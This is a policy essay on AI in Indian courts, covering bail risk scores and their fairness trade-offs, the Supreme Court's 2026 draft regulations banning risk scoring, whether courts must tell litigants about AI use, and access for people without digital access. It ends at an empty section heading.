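The best-known use of AI in an Indian bail case involved no score. In March 2023, as DW recounts, a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court stopped a bail hearing to type a question into ChatGPT. The judge, who was hearing the Jaswinder Singh case, asked about the jurisprudence on bail when the attackers had acted with cruelty. The judge wanted general background and, as Chandrachud stressed in 2024, did not rely on the answer in refusing bail.

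ChatGPT answered that the answer depended on the circumstances and the local law, but that courts might see people charged with cruel violence as dangerous and likely to flee, and so be less willing to release them. The High Court included the exchange in its order and told the trial court to disregard these comments.

This use would pass the second test under Jha's wording, because ChatGPT gave no probability and had no facts about Singh beyond the general description in the question, but it would probably fail under Andhrajyothy's. The answer resembled a crude risk score in one way, because it used a type of charge to predict how people facing that charge are likely to behave. A judge who absorbed that generalisation might be influenced by it as much as by a number, and would know even less about where it came from than a PSA user, who can look up the nine facts and their weights.

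### Reasons about one person

The usual argument against scores is that, under Article 21, the state must give anyone it detains before conviction a reason specific to them. A score only measures how often other people with similar records violated bail. If 30 of every 100 people in a category miss court and a judge detains all 100, then 70 people who would have appeared are jailed because their records resemble those of the other 30.

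If this argument rules out every generalisation, it also rules out those that judges already make. A judge who refuses bail because the accused has a passport, relatives abroad and no fixed address is relying on a belief about how such people behave. Nobody has direct knowledge of what one individual will do next month. The judge's belief may rest on a few memorable cases, whereas the score rests on hundreds of thousands.

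The stronger version is that the accused can know the reason for a score and still be unable to change it. Suppose someone missed a hearing last year because they were in hospital. A judge who hears this can stop treating the missed date as a sign of unreliability, but the PSA still adds two points. The accused can produce the discharge papers, offer a surety or move in with a brother who lives near the court. Each of these answers the worry about flight, but none changes the score. A defence lawyer can correct errors in the record, but the missed date is accurate, so it is hard to challenge even though it is misleading.

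That doesn't rule out showing a score to a judge who also hears about the hospital. The objection then becomes that judges will focus on the number and neglect the explanation, which depends on how judges behave. Chandrachud's test bans the score whatever weight the judge gives it.

Justice Anjaria's distinction between finding patterns across many cases and deciding a single one leads to a similar view. A High Court could study which bail conditions work best overall, and a magistrate could use the findings without anyone giving the accused a score.

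### Judges predict too, and not very well

The main objection to a ban is that judges will still make predictions without the score, and their predictions may be worse. The best-known evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, when state law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear.

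The researchers trained a program to predict missed court appearances from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, leaving out race. Nobody knew how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers made use of the courts' practice of assigning cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and had the program choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as the stricter judges did.

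In simulations, using the program could have reduced missed appearances by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. Among the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, judges had released nearly half, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

The researchers built a second program that only imitated the judges, by learning which defendants they usually released. It outperformed those judges, probably because it applied their usual practice consistently, while the judges sometimes departed from it for reasons that don't help, such as mood or a defendant's manner.

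Other research on New York supports this. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) found that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the judges' decisions, after allowing for differences in actual misconduct.

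These findings are a serious objection to the second test, because keeping scores out may keep some harmless people in jail. But they come from one American city more than a decade ago, and the gains are simulated on the assumption that judges obey the program, which they don't. The simulation also measures success by missed appearances or arrests, whereas an Indian judge must protect witnesses as well.

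Comparable evidence on Indian bail is scarce. The closest large study, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* by Ash, Asher and colleagues, examined more than five million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018 and found that judges were no more likely to acquit defendants of their own religion or gender. This is mildly reassuring, but the finding concerns acquittals, not bail, and judges of all groups may still share a prejudice against one group.

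### What happens when judges see a score

Kentucky was an early test of whether the gains would hold up in real courtrooms. A 2011 law required its judges to consider a risk score and made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed their practice sharply at first but then drifted back towards their old habits, and that the overall rise in releases was small. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate score.

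Overrides would be useful if judges based them on information the tool lacked. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using an American court where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may depart from it. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges can evidently use private information well, but a court would struggle to identify them in advance.

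*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with results less favourable to scores. In 1,891 first hearings, the court either gave the judge the PSA's output or withheld it. Seeing the output did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The researchers also calculated that the PSA and a large language model would each have done worse than the judge if used alone to make the decisions.

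The Wisconsin and New York results are compatible. The New York program learned from a large set of local cases and could combine many details, whereas the PSA adds up points for nine facts. The New York study also compared a program with judges on paper, while the Wisconsin trial measured what changed in court. Language models have improved a great deal since the trial's analysis, so its result for that model is a weak guide to what a language model could do in late 2026. A better model would still lack any information that came up only at the hearing.

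A ban under Chandrachud's test probably sacrifices less than the New York simulations suggest. Giving judges a simple score has brought modest benefits at best. The large gains would require either a much better tool or judges who follow the tool closely, and the second conflicts with his first test, which requires a human judge to decide.

### COMPAS and the fairness conflict

The argument over whether scores are fair dates mainly from a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and probation services use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants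 as higher risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the labels were equally reliable for both groups. Among the defendants COMPAS labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct because they measured different things. ProPublica's showed how many of the people who did not reoffend had been labelled higher risk, while Northpointe's showed how often that label was right.

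An invented example shows why the answers can differ. Suppose there are two groups of 100 accused people. The base rate, or the share who would fail if released (by missing court or committing an offence), is 50% in one group and 20% in the other. The tool works equally well for both groups on two measures: in each group, it flags 60% of the people who would fail, and 60% of the people it flags would fail.

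| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail if released | 50 | 20 |
| Would fail, and flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Would not fail | 50 | 80 |
| Would not fail, but flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person in group B. No one has programmed the tool to treat the groups differently. The gap follows from the base rates, as a formula that Chouldechova set out in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) makes clear:

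share wrongly flagged = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flags that are right, and c is the share of future failures that the tool catches. The formula gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10% for group B. If two groups have the same v and c but different p, the results must differ unless the tool makes no wrong flags.

A court could insist on an equal rate of wrongful flags instead, say 20% in each group, with the tool still catching 60% of failures. In group A it would flag 30 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag would be right 75% of the time. In group B it would flag 12 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag would be right only 43% of the time. A judge would have to read the same flag differently depending on the group, or else jail people in group B on much weaker grounds. Someone has to choose between these kinds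 of fairness, and a software supplier has no authority to make that legal and moral choice.

The same arithmetic applies to judges who decide without software. Any judge who detains some people and releases others has a rate of wrongful detention for each group, and these rates tend to differ where the groups' base rates differ. Scores leave a record from which someone can calculate the disparity. Such records allowed ProPublica to investigate COMPAS in a way that nobody has investigated the magistrates of a typical Indian district.

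COMPAS was not especially accurate either. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid showed short descriptions of Broward County defendants to people recruited online with no legal training. Their pooled guesses were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues found that algorithms had a clearer advantage when people, like judges, did not receive instant feedback on each guess.

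In India, the hardest problem would be the base rates. A developer cannot observe who commits crimes and would have to use arrests, which also depend on where the police look. The News Minute reports that members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for Dalits and many indigenous communities, make up 31.3% of prisoners awaiting trial in the places that supplied caste data, but were about a quarter of the population in the 2011 census. Muslims are 18.8% of those awaiting trial and were 14% of the population. The article also cites a 2019 survey in which about half of police personnel thought Muslims were "naturally prone" to committing crime.

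If officers who hold that belief stop and arrest Muslims more often for the same conduct, the records will show a higher base rate for Muslims. A score trained on those records will then reflect the officers' suspicion. Removing religion from the data would help only a little, because a postcode or surname can indicate religion. Checking for the problem would also be difficult, because places including Maharashtra, Delhi and Karnataka gave no caste data on their prisoners.

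### The ban in the draft Regulations

The draft that the Supreme Court of India published in June 2026 defines risk scoring in regulation 3(1)(zg). The term covers any use of an AI system to give an individual "a numerical or categorical score" presented as an estimate of the probability of future behaviour, such as an offence, reoffending or a failure to appear. The definition therefore includes labels such as "high risk" as well as figures such as "72%".

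Regulation 20(1)(d) prohibits risk scoring "for any purpose in Court processes", including scoring for flight risk, recidivism, bail eligibility, and the credibility of parties or witnesses. Regulation 20(1)(e) prohibits undisclosed or unexplainable systems wherever they may materially affect someone's rights or liberty, and regulation 20(1)(f) forbids using AI to predict or infer the future conduct of anyone involved in a case. Under regulation 20(2), no authority may relax these prohibitions. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* summarises the effect as a bar on scores for future offences, flight and bail.

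The draft is wider than Chandrachud's test in one respect and possibly narrower in another. It is wider because regulation 20(1)(f) applies even when nobody's liberty is at stake. A listing program that predicted whether a witness in a land dispute would turn up, to save the judge a wasted morning, would seem to breach an absolute prohibition. Banning such a harmless use is excessive, though courts can at least reduce absences without predicting them. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah found in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020) that text reminders in New York City cut missed appearances by 21%, and a court can send them to everyone.

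The draft may be narrower because it bans only scores from an AI system. Regulation 3(1)(m) defines AI as a machine-based system that infers and learns from data, and excludes general-purpose software unless it has AI built in. A clerk who filled in the PSA's points table by hand would not be using a machine, and one who added up the points in a spreadsheet might not be using AI. Yet the accused would face the same score, which would still not reflect the stay in hospital. Chandrachud's test also refers to AI, so it leaves the same gap. If the objection is to deciding a person's liberty by reference to other people's records, it should also apply to scores calculated without AI.

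Scores from outside the court are another weak point. If the police assign an accused person a risk category and the prosecutor includes it in the objections to bail, the police could argue that they made the prediction before any court process began. Regulation 20(1)(h) could support that argument because it lets parties submit AI-generated output as evidence if they fully disclose what it is. The better reading is that relying on the score at the hearing is a use in a court process, but a clause expressly covering outside scores would be safer than leaving magistrates to decide.

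### A score that can only favour release

A ban meant to protect liberty can also stop courts from using a tool to release people. If a court used a score only to identify low-risk prisoners for immediate release, and everyone else went before a judge as they do now, nobody would be in jail because of the score. With 371,440 people awaiting trial, courts might free thousands with even a modest tool.

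As Jha words it, the second test forbids using a probability score even in the accused's favour, because it prohibits all such scores in matters of personal liberty. Prokerala's version could allow this use, since it refers to "protection of individual liberty". The draft also forbids it, because "for any purpose" includes helping the accused.

A release-only score still affects the people it does not clear, which weakens the otherwise attractive case for an exception. Suppose 20 of 100 accused people would fail if released. The tool clears 60, of whom 6 would fail. The remaining 40 include the other 14, so their failure rate is 35%, compared with 20% for the whole group. Even if the score is hidden, a judge who knows how the system works can tell from a person's presence at the hearing that the tool did not clear them.

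The benefits would be unevenly spread too. In the fairness example, the tool leaves unflagged 30 of the 50 harmless people in group A (60%) and 72 of the 80 in group B (90%). If release depended on not being flagged, harmless people in group A would be much more likely than those in group B to stay in jail and wait for a hearing. They would be no worse off than today, provided judges did not become harsher towards those who remained, but the state would be deciding whom to release based on arrest records that its own police had produced.

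Section 479 gives Indian courts another way to release people faster, which weakens the case for accepting those drawbacks. Whether someone has served the required third or half of the maximum sentence depends on the charge, the date of arrest and any earlier conviction. A program could work out when each prisoner will reach that point and alert the jail superintendent, who has a legal duty to apply to the court. It would not predict anyone's behaviour, a clerk could check its result in a minute, and the judge would still sign the release. The government already promotes its e-Prisons portal for finding prisoners whose cases are due for review.

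The program would also have to handle exclusions, such as charges that carry a life sentence and prisoners with several cases pending. These exclusions probably explain part of the gap between the 968 people identified in 2024 and the nearly 30,000 who had waited more than three years. How much they explain is unknown, and running the program would be an easy way to find out.

A date calculator passes Chandrachud's second test because it produces no probability. The draft should be clearer about such programs. Regulation 20(1)(d) lists the "evaluation of bail eligibility" as a prohibited form of risk scoring, and a cautious High Court might apply this to a program that finds people eligible for bail. However, the definition of risk scoring requires an estimate of future behaviour, which suggests that the program is not covered. An express exemption for calculations based only on dates and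 charges would remove the doubt.

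## Telling litigants that AI was used

A prisoner can question a program's calculation of a release date only if someone mentions that a program made it. Chandrachud's third test, as Jha words it, requires courts to inform litigants whenever they use AI in a case. People often confuse this duty with two others, which the draft Regulations also contain:

| Duty | Who tells whom | What it makes possible | Draft regulation |
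|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The court tells the parties | A party can check or challenge an output in their own case | 43(1)–(2) |
| Declaration | A lawyer or litigant tells the court | The judge can ask how they verified a filing | 43(3)–(4) |
| Register | The court records the tools it has approved | If the court publishes the list, anyone can examine its choices | 37 |

A tenant may read on a website that the High Court has translation software, but she would need a notice to know whether it translated her lease. Yet most of the public argument since June has been about lawyers' declarations, which the third test doesn't mention.

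### Why a litigant should know

The main reason for notice comes from natural justice, the basic rules of fair procedure that bind Indian courts and tribunals, including the rule that people must be able to know and answer the case against them. In *Dhakeswari Cotton Mills v. Commissioner of Income Tax* (1954), a tax tribunal estimated a mill's profits using figures about other mills. The tax department had supplied the figures, and the mill never saw them. The Supreme Court set the tribunal's decision aside.

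As Chief Justice, Chandrachud applied the same rule in *Madhyamam Broadcasting v. Union of India* (2023). The government had cited national security in refusing to renew a Malayalam news channel's permission to broadcast, and had given its reasons to the High Court in a sealed cover. His judgment held the procedure unfair because the channel could not answer reasons it had not seen.

An AI summary that leaves out a tenant's rent receipts can do similar damage. But judges have always used law clerks, textbooks and their own notes without telling the parties, and natural justice has never required them to describe how they work. The argument for notice is therefore strongest where software adds to or changes the material the judge relies on, as a transcript, a translation or a newly found precedent does, and weak where it only corrects the judge's spelling.

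Notice could have kept fake precedents out of the order in the Mumbai insolvency case. They apparently came from the tribunal's own research, so neither side's lawyers could object to them before the order was issued. If the tribunal had sent both sides its list of authorities and invited comments, a short search would have exposed at least the three that did not exist.

### Whether disclosure earns trust

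Supporters also argue that openness about AI maintains public trust in the courts, but experimental evidence from outside the courts is less encouraging. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust* (2026) found that disclosing AI use reduces trust because it makes people doubt that the work is legitimate. Schilke and Reimann found a similar effect in 13 experiments in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), though trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

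Research on legal decisions suggests that the effect depends on what the AI did. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people online to rate the fairness of decisions made by a human, an AI system or both together. Full automation lowered perceived fairness, while combining human and AI may preserve trust. *The Rule of Law or Robots* used a nationally representative survey in Kenya to test reactions to AI law clerks, which inform a judge's decision without making it. Respondents considered an AI clerk's influence no less legitimate than a human clerk's.

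A notice that explains the judge's role may therefore reduce trust in a court less than one that says only that the court used AI. Nobody seems to have tested this on Indian litigants. Even if notice does reduce trust, the argument from natural justice still holds, because a party's confidence in a transcript is worth little if it depends on not knowing that a machine wrote it.

### How far "whenever" reaches

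A machine transcript of testimony is the easiest example of disclosure. The transcript becomes evidence, and the people best able to notice an error, such as a missing "not", are in the room. The judge can tell them in one sentence that software produced the transcript, as long as the judge does so before the witness signs it.

An AI-ordered cause list affects every case on it, every day, so individual notices would soon become clutter. But the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in that court, warned that listing and defect-checking can substantially affect litigants' rights even though they count as administrative, LiveLaw reports. A standing notice on the list could give the ranking criteria, and the court could give an individual explanation to anyone whose urgent request the software ranked low.

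**A research memo the judge discarded** is a harder case. *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Mishra, Narain and colleagues) proposes telling litigants that the judge consulted AI, what kind of output it gave, and whether the judge followed it. That would include a discarded memo, although judges would not have to give reasons merely for departing from one. Disclosing such memos has some merit, since the American magistrate judges in the damages experiment were influenced by a figure they had rejected. But losing parties would search every rejected memo for grounds of appeal, and judges don't publish their human clerks' memos either. A reasonable compromise would be to disclose a discarded memo only if it recommended or predicted a result.

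Search engines with AI summaries show why a rule requiring disclosure literally "whenever" AI is used would not work. Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* quotes the guidance for English judges, which says that AI is already in general use in search engines and predictive text. The draft's exclusion for general-purpose software wouldn't help, because it does not cover software with AI built in. Mishra and colleagues would delete the exclusion because nearly all digital tools now have AI features. They are right about the tools, but a notice that appears in every case gives nobody any information. A judge's use of such a search engine is worth disclosing only if the judge relies on the summary instead of following a link and reading the judgment itself.

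These examples suggest a narrower rule requiring courts to give notice when an AI output enters the record or could affect the result or its timing. The drawback is that someone in the court has to decide what could affect the result, and a literal reading of "whenever" does not allow that discretion.

### What a useful notice would contain

A line such as "AI may have assisted in this case" gives a litigant nothing to act on. A useful notice would name the task and the document, state who checked the output, and explain how to see it and object. For example:

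> Software translated your lease from Gujarati into English. A court translator compared the two texts on 3 March. You can collect both at the registry and ask for corrections until 17 March.

Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* also recommends that courts disclose a tool's limitations, including its margin of error. That is worth adding if the court has measured the error rate on its own documents. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not help the tenant find one.

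Litigants need to be told about the use of AI before the decision, because the draft offers them little help afterwards. Regulation 52 lets a party apply to the court over harm from a prohibited use of AI, but not over harm from a permitted one. The Chartered Accountants Association, Surat (2026), whose members represent taxpayers before tribunals, argued that harm is more likely to come from permitted tools, such as when one mistranscribes a deposition or wrongly rejects a filing on the last day allowed. Under the draft, litigants harmed in this way would have only ordinary legal remedies, which take time and money. The association wants regulation 52 to cover every AI incident and set a time limit for deciding complaints.

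Neither the third test, as the press reported it, nor the draft lets a litigant refuse the software and insist on a human transcriber or translator.

### What courts would have to disclose

As a general principle, Regulation 7 of the draft that the Supreme Court of India published in June requires "high standards of transparency and explainability" from every AI system in court processes. People must be able to understand how the system functions, what data it uses and how it reaches its output, and courts must explain this to judges, parties and the public "where appropriate". Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R object in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations* that this does not give litigants a right to an explanation, and that the draft does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

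Regulation 43(1) requires courts to inform the parties "in a timely and accessible manner" where an AI tool "materially assists" in case management, document analysis or judicial administration that may affect their proceedings. Regulation 43(2) extends this duty to all the uses permitted by regulation 19, which include transcription, translation and legal research. The word "materially" makes the duty narrower than Chandrachud's test, and probably more workable.

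Regulation 43(3) also requires courts to declare "any Court-initiated AI use in any Court process" on a form in Annexure II. The requirement has no materiality threshold, and the definition of a court process includes research and drafting. Read literally, the regulation would require a judge to declare AI use even for a memo that was discarded. It does not specify whether the declaration goes to the parties or only into a file, and the AI Committee published the draft regulations without the form.

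A court that failed to give notice might also breach regulation 20(1)(e), which bans any "undisclosed" AI system that may materially affect a party's rights. If "undisclosed" means undisclosed to the parties, a permitted transcription tool becomes prohibited when the court doesn't tell them about it, and a party harmed by the tool can then use regulation 52. If an entry in the court's register counts as disclosure, the ban adds much less protection. The final version should make clear which meaning applies.

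The AI Register under regulation 37 records each approved system, its purpose, its provider, any conditions, and its assessments, audits and incidents. Publication on the court's website is "subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security", which could justify withholding much of this. Regulation 45 is firmer because it requires High Courts, tribunals and commissions to publish an annual report summarising the systems in use, audit outcomes and incidents. Neither document would reveal a judge's private use of an unapproved chatbot, so the parties depend on the judge's honesty to learn of it.

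### What lawyers would have to declare

Lawyers and litigants have a broader duty. Under regulation 43(3), anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare or submit a document, pleading or evidence must file a declaration on a form in Annexure I, which is also unpublished. The judge may then ask which system they used, how much it contributed and how they checked it. The draft gives the parties no matching power to question the judge.

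Generative AI content must also go through central verification. Regulation 44 creates an AI Content Verification Authority to manage the standards, tools and protocols, but sets no time limit and makes no exception for urgent filings. Software could check citations in seconds, but if officials had to read each filing, filings would wait in a new queue before joining the existing one. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Regulatory Update Draft Regulations for use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts 2026* (2026) calls the combined duty of disclosure and verification onerous.

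SCAORA wants the Court to drop the lawyers' declaration. Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* reports SCAORA's argument that advocates are already personally responsible for every filing, and that routine disclosure could prejudice litigants or influence the judge. The trust experiments give some support to the concern about disclosure, since a judge might take a petition less seriously after reading that AI helped write it.

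Thyagarajan reports in *AI disclosure will make lawyers' lives difficult* that Justice Prathiba M. Singh of the Delhi High Court predicted in August that such disclosures would "all become templated affidavits". She added that opposing lawyers are likely to flag false material anyway. That gives some protection against a bad filing if the other side has a careful lawyer, but none against errors in research the judge does alone. The Surat accountants argue that if every word processor has AI in it, every filing will need a certificate, and registries will have a new defect to object to. They would limit the duty to filings whose substantive content AI generated, and exempt verified grammar checks, searches, transcription and translation. Exempting transcription and translation is risky for evidence, because a small error can change a witness's meaning.

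SCAORA proposes instead that advocates certify that they have personally verified every citation. This targets the actual harm and would also catch a mistake copied from an old textbook. But SCAORA would add this to the certificate for special leave petitions, which ask the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, whereas most cases are in the district courts. It also wouldn't address invented facts or altered recordings. It would be better to require a citation certificate in every court and an AI declaration only for evidence, where regulation 43(5) already requires disclosure of synthetic data.

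Chief Justice Surya Kant seems to favour some threshold too. The Pioneer's *CJI Surya Kant calls for AI disclosure rules* reports that he asked CLEA, a legal education body, for model rules on disclosing "material" use of AI. None of the bar's objections to the declaration is a reason for courts not to tell litigants that AI was used.

### Rules in other countries

England and Wales does not generally require judges to disclose AI use. The current guidance is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Wiggin's *AI and the judiciary* explains that a judge who follows it and uses AI as a "useful secondary tool" need not necessarily tell anyone, but must read the underlying documents and remains personally responsible for the result. Disclosure is not generally required because judges do not normally have to describe the research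 or preparation behind a judgment. English lawyers may have to disclose more than judges. In May 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, was consulting on AI declarations for those who prepare court documents, according to CMS's *Do we need more rules on use of AI in court proceedings* (2026).

Singapore does not require court users to declare AI use in advance, but they must be ready to identify AI-generated passages and explain how they checked them if a judge asks, as Chambers and Partners notes. New York's courts adopted a similar approach in October 2026. *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that lawyers there need not disclose AI use, but must verify every citation and document the check.

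Canada's Federal Court has required parties to declare AI-generated content in their filings since December 2023. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer relied on non-existent cases from an AI research tool, did not declare its use, and admitted it only after the court had asked repeatedly. A declaration rule depends on the honesty of those who must declare, which is a good argument for Singapore's and New York's emphasis on checking.

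The English rule for judges is harder to transfer to India because it relies on the judge to check the AI's work, and nobody on the bench did so in either the Vijayawada or the Mumbai case. The parties could look up the authorities afterwards, but by then they had an order against them and needed a higher court to set it aside.

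## Reaching people without digital access

A notice about AI use that is available only online is of little use to people without digital access. Chandrachud's fourth test, in Jha's paraphrase, is that the technology must reach them. Prokerala's report mentions only "wider access to justice". Neither report quotes him on this point, so it is unclear what a tool must do to pass.

### Three readings of the test

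Suppose a court offers an e-filing assistant, a smartphone app in English that helps people prepare and submit a case. The test could mean that the tool itself must not exclude anyone, that people must still have an offline route, or that the tool must leave people without digital access better off than before. The verdict depends on the reading and on what else the court provides:

| Reading | App only, paper filing abolished | App, with a paper counter still open | App, with staff who also use it for visitors in their own language |
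|---|---|---|---|
| The tool excludes nobody | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| An offline route remains | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| People without access are better off | Fails | Fails | Passes if they file sooner or with fewer mistakes |

The word "reach" favours the third reading, but that reading fits poorly with the boring tools Chandrachud wants. A transcription program doesn't directly help a litigant without a phone. It may shorten her hearing, but if such an indirect benefit counts, nearly every useful tool passes the test.

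An offline route is easier to check, but a court can have one that works badly. Suppose the registry takes 14 days to register a paper filing and one day to register a filing from the app. If the court lists cases in order of registration, someone who files by app almost two weeks later will be listed ahead of someone who filed on paper. People who file on paper will then wait longer for a hearing than they did before the app, even though paper filing is no slower. Listing cases by filing date would fix this.

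The most workable version of the test is therefore whether people have an offline route that costs no more than the digital one and gets them a hearing at least as soon. Improving the position of people without digital access is a sensible aim for a court's technology programme as a whole, but too much to demand of each piece of software.

### Who lacks access

The statistics ministry's telecom survey of early 2025 found that about 86% of Indian households had internet access at home, and nearly as many had a smartphone. But household figures do not show who owns the phone. In the same survey, just under half of rural women aged 15 or over owned a mobile phone of any kind, compared with about four-fifths of rural men.

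In the National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 25% of women and 49% of men in rural areas said they had used the internet at least once, compared with 52% of women and 73% of men in cities. Among women, the share ranged from 21% in Bihar to 77% in Sikkim. All these figures will have risen since, but the order of the groups has probably changed less.

Official figures by income are older still, dating from the national sample survey of 2017–18. At that time, 9% of the poorest fifth of households had internet access, compared with about half of the richest fifth. Cheap data and smartphones have since narrowed that gap considerably, but it is still hard to scan a forty-page petition on a cheap phone with a cracked screen.

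Language excludes more people than the lack of a phone does. In the 2011 census, only about one in ten Indians reported speaking English. Four High Courts allow Hindi alongside English, and state governments set the languages of the lower courts. An English-only app would therefore be least useful in the district courts, where most cases are. Roughly a fifth of Indians over the age of six cannot read, so even a translated app would not help them unless it also worked by voice.

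Some people have a phone and still don't know where to take a complaint. UNDP's *Enhancing Access to Justice in India* reports that more than half of women from Scheduled Tribes and De-notified Tribes (communities that colonial law classed as criminal) were completely unsure where to seek justice, more than twice the rate among men in those communities. It also cites the family health survey, in which 87% of women who had experienced violence by their husbands never sought any help. Only 7% of the rest, or fewer than one in a hundred of all the women who had experienced such violence, approached a formal institution. For such a woman, using an app on a phone she shares with her husband may be no safer than going to the police station.

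### Legal aid at 6.46 rupees a year

Chandrachud also complained that India spends only 6.46 rupees per person a year on legal aid, which, Jagran reports him saying, will not even buy a cup of tea. The figure comes from the India Justice Report 2025 and appears to be for the financial year 2022–23, for which Common Cause's *Is Legal Aid Working for the Poor?* gives a rounded national average of Rs 6. Sikkim spent Rs 109 per person, Tripura Rs 59 and Mizoram Rs 36. Part of the difference is probably because small states have to run a full legal aid authority for few people.

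Richer states don't spend much more on legal aid. Paliath (2025), in *India's 11 richest states allocate only 4% of budget for police, judiciary*, reports that those states spend an estimated Rs 10 per person on legal aid, Rs 353 on the judiciary and Rs 1,667 on the police, which is about 167 times the spending on legal aid.

The Legal Services Authorities Act of 1987 entitles women, children, members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, people with disabilities and people in custody to free legal services whatever their income. Others qualify if they earn less than a set ceiling. Legal aid can pay for a lawyer, court fees and the drafting of papers, and the same authorities organise *lok adalats*, sittings at which parties settle disputes by agreement. According to PIB, there are national, state and district authorities, and the Chief Justice of India heads the national one. Chandrachud therefore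 headed the system for two years. His figure seems to describe a year whose last months fell within that period.

The average of 6.46 rupees per person is spread over the whole population, so it understates the spending on each person who receives help. For 1.4 billion people, it comes to about Rs 900 crore. The national authority counted about 1.2 million recipients of legal aid and advice in 2022–23, so the spending was at most Rs 7,500 for each of them, and less after subtracting the cost of *lok adalats* and awareness camps. That might pay for a simple application, but hardly for a good lawyer through a long trial.

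The budget for the third phase of e-Courts, by comparison, averages about Rs 1,800 crore a year over 2023–2027. India is spending twice as much on putting its courts online as it spent on legal help for the people who use them. Some of the e-Courts money goes to help desks, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of software is not the main obstacle for poor litigants.

### Help desks, phone lines and chatbots

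People who are offline reach digital courts mainly through the e-Sewa Kendra, a help desk in a court building. Staff there scan papers, help with e-filing and virtual hearings, and send copies of orders by email or WhatsApp, according to a ministerial reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024). The desks matter more as courts move away from paper, because people without a device need help to see digital records. Courts have digitised over 753 crore pages of records so far, according to the Press Information Bureau's *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026).

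Lokmat Times reported in March 2026 that the government had set up 2,444 of these desks. The law minister told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that the aim is a fully functional desk in every court complex. IMPRI's *eCourts Mission Mode Project* also lists this among the main deliverables of the third phase. The desks are cheap. Karnataka's allocation of Rs 20.54 crore for 234 desks comes to about Rs 880,000 each.

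National usage figures are hard to find because each High Court keeps its own. In a reply published by the Parliament of India, the High Court of Madras reported 298 desks in 250 court complexes, up from four in the previous phase. It reported roughly 20 to 30 queries a day, depending on the size of the complex. If every desk handles that many, the total is about 6,000 to 9,000 a day. The reply does not separate lawyers from litigants or give the share of visitors who got what they needed. Visitors still have to travel to a court building, which costs them a day's wages and a bus fare.

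Tele-Law, which the law ministry started in 2017, offers free legal advice near where people live. A villager without a phone or computer can go to a Common Service Centre, a local shop or office that handles government paperwork online, where the operator connects them to a lawyer by phone or video. People with a phone can also call directly. By 2025 the ministry had counted more than one crore (ten million) consultations, but that figure doesn't show whether the advice was right or whether anyone then obtained a remedy.

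Chatbots could extend this. Jugalbandi, which Indian researchers and Microsoft launched in 2023, answers questions about government schemes over WhatsApp in ten Indian languages. Users can speak their questions. Software turns the speech into text and translates it into English, a language model answers from official documents, and the software translates the answer back and reads it aloud. A legal version could work the same way. Regulation 19 of the draft Regulations permits chatbots that guide litigants through procedure, under human oversight, as well as text-to-speech, Braille and similar tools for people with disabilities or language barriers. Few published studies have evaluated such chatbots with Indian litigants.

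### Rao's objection

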